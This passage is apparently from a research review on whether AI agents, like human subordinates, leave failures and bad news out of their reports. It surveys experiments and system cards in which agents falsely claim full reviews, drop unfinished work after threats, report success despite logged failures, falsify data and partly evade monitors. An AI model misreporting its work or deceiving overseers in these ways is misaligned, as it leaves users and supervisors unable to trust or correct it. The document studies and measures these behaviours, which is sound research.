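The newer models thus still misreport their own work, though the figures aren't comparable with those from the tests with broken tools. Grok 4.6 mostly left the gap out of its reports, like the company commander, while Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed it or made a false claim. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

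The false claims concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents missed 58.2 percent of these defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4 percent in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8 percent, in runs where they disclosed an incomplete review, but readers of those reports at least knew that the files needed another look.

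Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects for which all the evidence had appeared in their context. They therefore passed on most of the bad news they found about other people's work, but usually did not report that their own review was incomplete. The likeness to people is partial, because most of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet about problems other than their own. The comparison is also rough, because the experiment had no matching good findings and an agent asked to look for defects has good reason to list them.

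The task design probably raises the rates. The researchers developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the sets of files larger and more tangled because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates describe long, tedious reviews, not office work in general. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each report disclosed its gaps, but the log showed whether there were any, which leaves less room for the judge to go wrong.

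All these experiments count reports that are too favourable, but none counts reports in which an agent completes its work and then says it didn't. If every task fails, a wrong report about success can only be too favourable, so even an agent that reported success or failure at random would look optimistic. An experimenter would have to include tasks that succeed to show that agents prefer good news.

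### How a senior agent handles its subordinates' reports

A brigade commander who doubts a report can ask for the log or send another patrol, and an orchestrator with the right tools can do something similar. In the file reviews, however, delegation did not improve reporting. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Teams covered all the files more often than agents working alone, but when they left a gap, 83 to 100 percent of their reports did not disclose it, depending on the model. This rate was higher than for agents working alone among the Claude models, and close to 100 percent either way among the GPT models. An orchestrator may have no information about which files its subagents skipped. In that case, its claim of a full review is partly uncertainty absorption, and the information was lost at the subagent level.

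Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested the senior agent separately by fixing the subordinates' reports in advance and changing one thing at a time. They used three hierarchies whose rules specify how the senior person must treat material from below: scientific peer review, the US Supreme Court and British parliamentary inquiries. Eight models took the senior roles in more than 12,000 runs.

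In the peer-review tests, the agents had the full paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three reviews made generic, templated remarks and argued against the conference's actual decision. The fourth cited details of the paper and argued for that decision. One agent wrote a recommendation, and another, which could read all the same material, made the final decision. That decision agreed with the three generic reviews in 48 percent of cases, ranging from 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 percent for GLM-5.3.

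Those figures overstate how much the majority persuaded the models, because a model that reads only the paper sometimes disagrees with the conference too. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens, and accounting for it leaves about 17 of the 48 points as the effect of the reviews. The effect was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

The senior agents showed no overall preference for good news, though individual models did. They went along with vague criticism of accepted papers in 50 percent of cases and with vague praise for rejected ones in 46 percent. Across both versions of the instructions that the researchers tried, GPT-5.6 Luna went along with criticism of accepted papers 72 percent of the time but with praise for rejected ones only 15 percent. GLM-5.3-Flash did the reverse, going along with criticism 16 percent of the time and with praise 50 percent. Whether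 a weak report of good or bad news gets through may therefore depend on which model is used as the senior agent.

The extra layer was a weak check and corrected almost nothing. In 933 of 944 runs, the agent that made the decision agreed with the recommendation it received, even though it could read the paper and the reviews itself.

Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In the court tests, one lawyer misstated the history of the case, such as what the lower court had decided, and the file contained the correct version. Only 2.9 percent of rulings repeated the error. In the inquiry tests, two witnesses each made a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. Depending on the model, between 20 and 65 percent of the claims that appeared in the final report had lost both limitations. An engineer's estimate that a bridge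 will hold "at Tuesday's water level" would be at similar risk of losing that condition. The tests didn't compare good and bad news, so they don't show whether one loses its limitations more often than the other.

The number of subordinates who argue for a false claim strongly affects whether a supervising agent accepts it. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one representative agent answer questions with known answers after reading the opinions of five peers. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five were wrong, and that of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent when all five were. Longer arguments and arguments from a larger model lowered accuracy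 more. Several subagents may therefore fail to correct each other, because if they run on the same model and make the same mistake, the orchestrator sees a majority for the wrong answer.

Most of the models that Ko and colleagues used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, though a reasoning model showed a similar weakness. Their peer agents also had secret orders to mislead, which is a harsher test than subordinates who soften bad news. The generic reviewers did not sway Claude Opus 5, which suggests that some current models resist majorities better, at least when they can read the original document.

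### Objections that drop out of a team

Bad news can also disappear because the team stops writing to the member who reports it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In ten scenarios, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a client proposal. These scenarios were based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies, so the most profitable advice was likely to be harmful. In two other scenarios, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

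The teams met the business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy scenarios, the researchers measured ethics by how well a proposal fitted Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents sometimes refused the job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after all refusals were removed. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

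The emails show one way this happens. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and went on sending their work to those who were willing. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore drew mostly on colleagues without objections. A commander who received such a proposal might never learn that anyone had objected, even if no agent had softened a message.

Shen and colleagues also blame the division of labour. An agent that works on a narrow part of the problem drops ethical constraints that apply to the whole, much as Bella's imagined technologist attended only to his own tasks. But their study measured what the teams proposed and built, not how accurately the agents reported, so it is evidence that teams filter out dissent but not that they favour good news about facts. The researchers also don't claim that every model shows the gap.

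### Evidence lost in messages or left unused

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tests to study groups whose members each know something that the others don't. Suppose three officers must choose between a northern and a southern road. All of them know two advantages of the northern road, and each knows a different serious drawback of it. Each officer alone would recommend the northern road, but together they know enough to reject it. If they report only their recommendations, the commander will hear unanimous approval. Xie and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which groups of agents could not reliably combine decisive facts of this kind. They also cite separate experiments on game development in which telling the agents that a chief executive was in charge made little difference.

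*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three possible causes of a wrong group decision: the message format cannot carry the necessary information, the sender doesn't select the relevant facts, or the reader receives them but doesn't use them. The wrong decision alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Their example of an inadequate format involves two connectors, but a prefabricated bridge works equally well. Two depots each hold half of a bridge, and each half has a type A or type B coupling with equal probability. If each depot reports only the chance that the halves will fit, both correctly report 50 percent, and the commander learns nothing. If each reports its coupling type, she knows whether the halves fit. Because the halves are equally likely to fit or not, the two types together carry one bit about the outcome, while the two honest estimates carry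 none. By the data-processing inequality, headquarters cannot recover that bit from the estimates.

Chu and Shen tested this with orders and product specifications. When two agents reported only probabilities, the best way of combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications themselves, the final reader was right in all 60. The two larger models' estimates were exactly right, so the whole gap came from the reporting format.

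In the test of selection, one agent had a table of up to 64 service decisions and another knew which entry the team needed. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. Sending as much of the table as would fit produced 74 right answers out of 100, while asking for the entry first produced 100. A subagent that must guess what its orchestrator needs to know is in the same position as an agent sending the table without being asked for a particular entry. Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, had trouble with the better method and failed to send the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

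The reader sometimes answered incorrectly even when the message was complete. When a compact code let a table of 1,024 entries fit into one message, the reader answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when the researchers let it use eight times as many tokens for reasoning.

None of this information was good or bad news, and the tests used synthetic puzzles and small open models. The tests are most useful for diagnosing why a team failed. If the pier is gone and the road subagent writes only "structural concerns", the information was lost in its message. If it reports that the pier is gone and the orchestrator still lists the route as viable, the orchestrator failed to use the information, and better reports from the subagent won't help.

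### Whether agents report differently to a boss

People hold back bad news more when it concerns the recipient or when the recipient can punish them. No sound published experiment seems to have tested this in AI agents by having them report the same bad news to a superior, a peer and a supervisor who penalises bad reports, though a few come close to testing parts of this.

Threats appear to make agents' reports less honest. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of three kinds of task, agents gave deceptive reports more often under pressure than in neutral conditions. In one case, an agent had left a piece of code unmodified, and the researchers warned it that reporting this honestly would bring an immediate penalty. But they also pushed it to deliver quickly, so the threat wasn't the only difference from the neutral run.

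In a Spotify task from *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some items and remove others. It completed the additions, then abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. The report resembles one from a frightened subordinate, though the notice also changed what the agent did. Other agents in the benchmark gave false reports after ordinary failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, ran out of its quota before deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted them all.

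Bad news about the recipient is closer to what the classic MUM experiments tested. In one scenario in *Trilemma* (2026), an agent works for Bob and may come to suspect that a colleague is avoiding him. The agents that reached this conclusion generally told him, but they usually attributed it to others and almost never gave a reason. Of the eight that considered the idea but didn't report it, six had dismissed it. The agents show little sign of the reluctance that people showed towards Glenn Lester. However, the scenario had no neutral third party to compare Bob with, so a smaller reluctance could have gone unnoticed.

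Some evidence also suggests that models adjust their judgements to how those judgements will be used. Xie and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Lynch and others in which the planned use of a label biased the label a model gave. A text's destination may matter here, as it may have when an anxious post turned hopeful in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay chain, but neither study varied the reader's rank.

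A better experiment would also have to separate fear from obedience. If a supervisor says she will penalise reports of failure, an agent that leaves out a failure may be avoiding the penalty, or it may have concluded that she doesn't want to hear about failures. People can have either reason too, but the two are harder to tell apart in a language model, which receives threats and instructions as the same kind of text. Zhu and colleagues found many false claims of success when the user pressed for concealment and almost none when the user was only in a hurry, which suggests that agents respond more to what the user seems to want than to pressure in general.

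An experimenter could separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of the reader's hopes by having different people penalise the agents and read their reports. In one version, the commander wants the truth about a damaged bridge, but an inspector who never reads the report penalises agents whose tasks fail. In the other, nobody penalises the agents, but the commander has made clear that she hopes the route is open. If agents soften their reports only in the first version, they are responding to the penalty. If they do so only in the second, they are responding to the commander's hopes. In both versions, the agent would also report its finding to a maintenance log, so that the experimenter could tell whether it had found the damage.

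## Evidence on whether models learn the tendency from human text

Agents leave failures out of their reports much as employees do, but this doesn't show that they learned the habit from people. A language model learns from human writing, some of it presumably by subordinates who toned down bad news, and it may imitate them. Later training may instead reward answers that people like or that look complete. An agent may also treat a failure as minor because the signal of it was weak. Guo and colleagues blame later training and weak signals for their agents' misreporting. They compare the agents to human subordinates but don't list imitation as a cause.

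Developers train a model in stages, which helps in testing these explanations. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

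| Explanation | Before and after preference training | Reader's rank | Reports that no one will punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of subordinates | A base model already softens bad news when it writes as a subordinate | More softening for a superior than for a peer | Less softening, if the model also learned when people feel safe |
| Rewards for pleasing or complete-looking answers | Softening appears or grows in later training | Matters only if it hints at what the reader wants | Softening continues, because the reward acted during training |
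| Weak failure signals | Similar before and after | No effect | No effect, but clearer signals reduce misreporting |

The explanations can all be true at once. Imitation is the hardest to refute because human text includes blunt engineers and whistleblowers as well as people who soften bad news, so almost any behaviour could count as imitating someone.

### Flattery at each stage of training

No published study seems to have compared how base models and the models further trained from them report bad news to a superior. The closest comparisons concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear. Researchers commonly attribute it to preference training.

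*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that view on three small models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. One test challenged the models' correct answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another counted how often a model sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50 percent would be neutral. A third scored the models' personal advice for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance and acceptance of the user's premises.

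| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
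| Sides with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flatters in personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The base models already sided with users about 72 percent of the time. Flattery in personal advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning. Emotional validation and avoidance of direct guidance rose sharply at fine-tuning in all three models, whereas the base models already accepted users' premises. Of these behaviours, avoiding direct guidance is the closest to softening bad news.

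Yang and colleagues found that base models gave in to rebuttals most often, which seems to contradict *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers, and every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. The two results may not conflict, because the rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used escalated to justifications and citations, which a base model may treat as new evidence.

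Yao and colleagues also put a claim about the answer before the question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. A claim from a professor already shifted every base model's probabilities more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten comparisons of this kind for each pair of a base model and its released descendant, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow misleading cues, but it counted changed answers, and a claim can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer.

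Pretraining can therefore teach a model to weigh a speaker's standing. This is the best evidence that sensitivity to status comes from text, but believing a professor over an unreliable stranger is reasonable and differs from softening news for a superior. Base models also aren't shaped only by human writing. Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

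### Whether raters reward agreeable answers

Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could still teach models to please if raters prefer pleasing answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators often chose flattering answers over correct ones. However, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of the evidence that preference training increases flattery is observational. This evidence often leaves unclear whether the ratings or the training algorithm caused the increase.

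Yang and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with flattery and measured how strongly each training text activated it. Preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones for all three models, so the ratings favoured flattery. But the example answers used in fine-tuning activated it about as strongly on average as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

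Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of those example answers, so human ratings could have shaped the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out. If that happened, the jump at fine-tuning would come from imitating assistants that had learned to please, not from imitating nervous employees.

Flattery also can't explain all of the agents' misreporting. In the file reviews, Smyth and colleagues gave the agents no opinion to echo, but the agents still misled the reader in most of the incomplete reviews.

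### Rewards that favour an unverifiable "all clear"

Training can favour good news even when nobody prefers it, because good news is often harder to check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A test can confirm a reported bug if the model gives an input that triggers it, but no test can confirm that a program has no bugs.

Suppose the reward pays *b* for the answer "correct", whether or not it is true, and *r* for a confirmed bug, and that the model's bug reports hold up with probability *p*. On a faulty program, "correct" pays *b* for certain, and reporting the bug pays *pr* on average. Training should then favour the honest answer when

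*pr* / *b* > 1.

Before this training, 73.5 percent of one model's bug reports were confirmed. With equal rewards for a confirmed bug and an answer of "correct", the model therefore did better on average by calling a faulty program correct. To remove that incentive, the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times as large. Across logic puzzles, code and school maths, honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold. Some runs just below it also stayed honest, because the model's supporting evidence improved fast enough during training.

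In one of the logic tasks, a simple test of the model's internal activity could still tell true from false after the model's answers no longer did. The collapsed model still had the information, and unlike a human subordinate, it had no career to protect. An inspector would have the same incentive as the model if she earned a fee for every bridge she passed but was paid for failing one only if a colleague found the same crack.

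The direction of the bias depends on the reward. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised *pr* / *b* to 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs faulty. The bias wouldn't reverse like this if the models had copied a fixed habit of reporting good news from people.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of honest failure reports in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They taught a small model to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed, then kept training it while rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 repeated runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 percent, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The average admission rate fell only from 68 to 63 percent, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate.

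The reward did discourage admissions of failure, though. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the worse ones less likely, including any admissions they contain. In a small trial, shielding those words from this penalty raised admissions by 19 points on average. But over whole runs, chance differences mattered more. The researchers had also taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to use it, and its frequency varied from 0 to 90 percent between runs. With a clear rule, the model's use of the phrase became almost perfectly consistent. Rewarding only success may therefore let honesty about failure change by chance instead of steadily removing it. The experiment doesn't show what a base model would do, because the researchers had first taught the model to admit failure.

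### Failures that the agent's log records

Weak signals of failure explain some misreporting well, since agents in the fabrication experiment were honest about clearly marked tool failures. An unread file, like those in the file reviews, produces no error message.

But some agents record a failure and then report success. In a security task in *DecepEval*, an agent had to revoke login credentials but couldn't reach the system that held them. It noted that it didn't know whether the credentials still worked and that it hadn't finished the required independent check, then reported the revocation as complete. Its instructions had urged it to report success, which may explain the report. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested had no such instructions, yet some of them, like the one asked for the anticoagulant dose, also logged the problem and then gave a definite answer. A stronger signal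 might have changed what these agents reported, but the weak signal wasn't the whole cause.

### A subordinate without a career

Employees described fears for their jobs and relationships, but an agent has no wage or promotion to lose, so the same omission may have a different cause. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) offers a structural explanation. Subagents have information that the orchestrator lacks, and their goals can differ from its goals. Employers face the same problem with employees, even when the employees aren't afraid.

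Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether rank and career prospects affect a model's judgement. Agents played a senior associate at an audit firm and made estimates, such as how much a client should set aside for unpaid debts. Someone then told them, giving no new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. The study tested 12 combinations of model and amount of reasoning.

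| Who challenged the estimate | Settings in which the average estimate moved significantly more than after a neutral request |
|---|---|
| The partner in charge of the audit | 9 of 12 |
| A colleague of equal rank | 7 of 12 |
| A reviewer of equal rank from another firm | 7 of 12 |

The partner moved estimates significantly more than the colleague did in six settings, so rank mattered for some models. The client's finance chief had the least influence. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes raised their estimates but almost never lowered them. A higher reserve estimate is worse news for the client, so when these models changed their estimates, they usually moved towards bad news.

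In some versions, the partner said the agent was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening. Ambitious employees filter more, but these hints didn't make the agents more compliant in any setting. Compared with an irrelevant remark, the hints made the agents move less towards the challenger's view and raised the share of cases they escalated by 41 percentage points. Both hints also praised the agent's work, and for several models Wang couldn't separate the praise's effect on the estimates from that of the career incentive.

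This counts against the idea that models copy ambitious subordinates, but the agents may have been reproducing other human text, such as the audit profession's ethics code. The code lists a job offer from a client as a threat to independence but doesn't list promotion within the firm. The agents likewise called the job opening a threat far more often than the promotion. An explicit temptation also resembles an exam question, and an ambitious trainee would know the right answer. Wang didn't test whether an agent would hide its own mistake from the partner.

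A model can also write like a fearful subordinate without feeling fear, because such language often follows threats in its training text. The music-playlist agent in *AgentDecept*, which left unfinished work out of its report after a threat, may have done this. Training rewards can also discourage bad news, much as career incentives do for employees. If admissions of failure scored badly during training, the model may keep leaving them out even when nobody can punish it.

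### Human-like patterns that nobody copied

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, studied how beliefs interfere with logic. People often accept an invalid argument if its conclusion sounds true. For example, they are more likely to accept "some students write essays" than "some students are professors" when neither follows from the premises. Models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 showed the same bias on newly written problems, so they couldn't have memorised people's answers. On a harder task that involved testing a rule with cards, the large models generally did better than people and made different errors. A shared bias therefore need not come from copying people's mistakes. Both people and models may have learned what is usually true and let it influence how they judge arguments.

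Optimistic reports could arise in a similar way. Most bridges stand, most files open and most tasks succeed, so a model that fills a gap with the most likely content will usually fill it with good news. The road subagent that couldn't open the load calculations might write what reports usually contain there. This conjecture could be tested by checking whether the same model errs towards bad news when failure is normal, for example in a town where shelling has destroyed most of the bridges.

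Models don't seem to directly copy the style of people's messages either. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares more than 600 workplace emails and finds that models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's were more varied. Models are also inconsistent about softening. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models refused requests explicitly 90 percent of the time and without hedging, whereas people often cushion a refusal. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), by contrast, models often corrected users' factual errors indirectly or mixed the correction with affirmation, and most forms of correction didn't reliably make it clear to readers that a statement was false. If models had simply learned tact from human text, they would probably soften refusals too.

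### Changing what models read

The most direct way to test whether models learn a tendency from human text is to change the text they are trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

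*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related experiment by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that separated such cheating from bad behaviour in general. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) argues that a model can acquire beliefs from text that only expresses a reaction to them.

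These experiments show that descriptions in training text can change how a model behaves. Accounts of cautious subordinates may plausibly do the same, especially as base models already weigh speakers by their standing. But the documents in the first two experiments concerned AI systems and cheating, not employees who report to a boss, and the researchers didn't measure whether reports were softened. Whether models learn from human text to soften bad news for their superiors is therefore untested.

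To test whether models learn the habit from text, researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with extra memos in which subordinates soften bad news and the other with the same memos written plainly. Both models would then report the damaged bridge to a commander and to a maintenance log, before and after each later stage of training. If models inherit the habit, the one trained on softened memos should soften its report to the commander more than the other does, even as a base model. If the two differ only before fine-tuning, later training has overridden the effect of the memos. If they never differ, they didn't learn the habit from the memos, and rewards, weak signals or the expectation that bridges usually stand would better explain any softening.

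## Reports from deployed agent systems and military staffs

Companies that sell AI agents can measure how often their products leave failures out of reports by testing a model before release and by checking what it does when their own staff use it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the results in documents called system cards. The rates below are the companies' own figures, except for a few from outside testers they invited. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have started using similar models to condense their reports, but far less is public about how accurate the condensed versions are.

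### A search tool that did not work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, includes a test of whether a model admits that something went wrong. The model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model fails to mention this in its final message.

| Model and setting | Final messages that did not mention the missing tool |
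|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 minutes of simulated time | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30 minutes | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 hours | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one year | 2.5% |

The time limits imitate long-running work by giving the model a deadline and a simulated clock. They made little difference, but replacing the model made a very large one. An organisation that kept using GPT-5.6 Sol for another year would therefore receive much less honest reports of this kind than one that switched models.

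The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. In the original version, Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra, while the ratio in the table is near fifty. OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of its tests, which may explain the difference.

A second test, on coding, counts final messages that mislead the user about what actions the model completed, what tools it had access to, what checks it ran, or whether it is working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In the updated version, it did so nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a smaller new model.

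Rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because both tests leave out an instruction that OpenAI adds in its own products to discourage this behaviour, and the coding tasks were chosen to provoke it. But Astra's 1.6 percent doesn't measure how often it would admit to an incomplete review, because a missing search tool is easier to notice than an unopened file.

### Flags in everyday coding work

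For an estimate closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. In each replay, the earlier conversation stayed the same and Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Overstating confidence and overclaiming success usually count as low severity, while level 3 covers actions such as deleting stored data without asking.

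| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

About one task in seven still led to a low-level flag with the newer model. The monitor tracks eleven kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and concealed uncertainty, both of which OpenAI lists among the categories that became less common. The rate of misleading reports would therefore be below 14 percent if the monitor caught everything, but it could be higher if the monitor missed some.

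The fall in flags may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so a monitor could flag Astra less often partly because there is less to detect. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Excluding those cases did not shrink the gap in severe flags, but most severe flags concern what the agent did, so this doesn't settle whether Astra's reports became more honest.

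Apollo Research, an outside group, spent three days testing Astra for deliberate deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When a human asked about the false claim afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated it or did not correct it. A commander who doubts a report would first ask its author, and here that check sometimes failed. Apollo puts little weight on the low rate, because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

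### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was less "lazy" than Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its authority and in how it told users about its work. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive than Astra in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Neither account gives a rate, but models can evidently become less honest about their work from one version to the next.

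A model trained harder to finish its work might also claim more often to have finished, which would explain why laziness improved as honesty got worse. This is a guess, and OpenAI hasn't named a cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will look for the root cause, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. That suggests OpenAI expects later training to fix the problem, though it could instead hide a tendency the base model already has.

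### Anthropic's newest model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims the model has the best scores of any so far on its automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company has also widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are useful here because the only honest report is that the task failed. But an overall score combines many kinds of behaviour, so a model can improve on average and still overstate its work. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5, the model that Opus 5.5 replaces, claimed a full review in most of the file reviews it had left incomplete.

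Outside testing did not fill this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days before release to study whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, and explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but an agent that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still tell a user that it checked a file it never opened.

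The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the card for a model released in May 2026 shows much better honesty, especially in agents' work. He also notes that the model got worse at resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. He thinks the likely reason is that Anthropic removed some training against such attacks because it encouraged dishonesty. If so, a developer may have to give up some security to get more candid reports.

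The other commentary, *Section 4a*, is a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports large reductions in omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But it also reports that a 24-hour review before internal release missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only when it monitored its staff's use of the model. Pre-release results may therefore miss some of what happens in daily work.

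### What subagents tell the agent above them

In September 2026 OpenAI also launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and often delegate work to subagents. The reporting tests described above all score a final message to the user, so they don't measure what a subagent tells the agent that created it. Anthropic's test of its multi-agent research system didn't measure this either.

Suppose an orchestrator has five subagents, each with a broken tool, and that subagents report a broken tool as often as the same model does when it answers a user. Astra fails to report 1.6 percent of the time, so at least one of five Astra subagents would fail to report in about 8 percent of cases (1 − 0.984⁵). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, at least one would fail to report almost every time. The calculation also assumes that the five behave independently, which copies of one model may not do.

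One of OpenAI's tests of dots comes close to checking how agents handle misleading reports they receive. It gave dots notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions, to see whether they looked at the underlying evidence and stayed within their authority. They failed none of the 151 tasks, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent. The result is encouraging for an orchestrator that can open the evidence, but less informative about one that receives only a two-line summary. OpenAI also acknowledges that its measurements of communication between agents don't cover agents that work for the same user in the same Codex setup, although it noticed them contacting each other in internal testing.

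### How military staffs and intelligence agencies use AI summaries

Public descriptions of military systems rarely include error rates, but they are detailed enough for a rough count of the automated steps between an observation and the first person who reads the result. A step is any program that turns one text or image into another. Most of the descriptions date from 2024 and 2025, and the tools may have changed since.

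The best-known system began as Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now shows such detections on a map with other data, and NATO bought a version in 2025. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work with about 20 people. Comparable work took about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so few people, it is less likely that someone who remembers the original report will see a misleading line on the screen.

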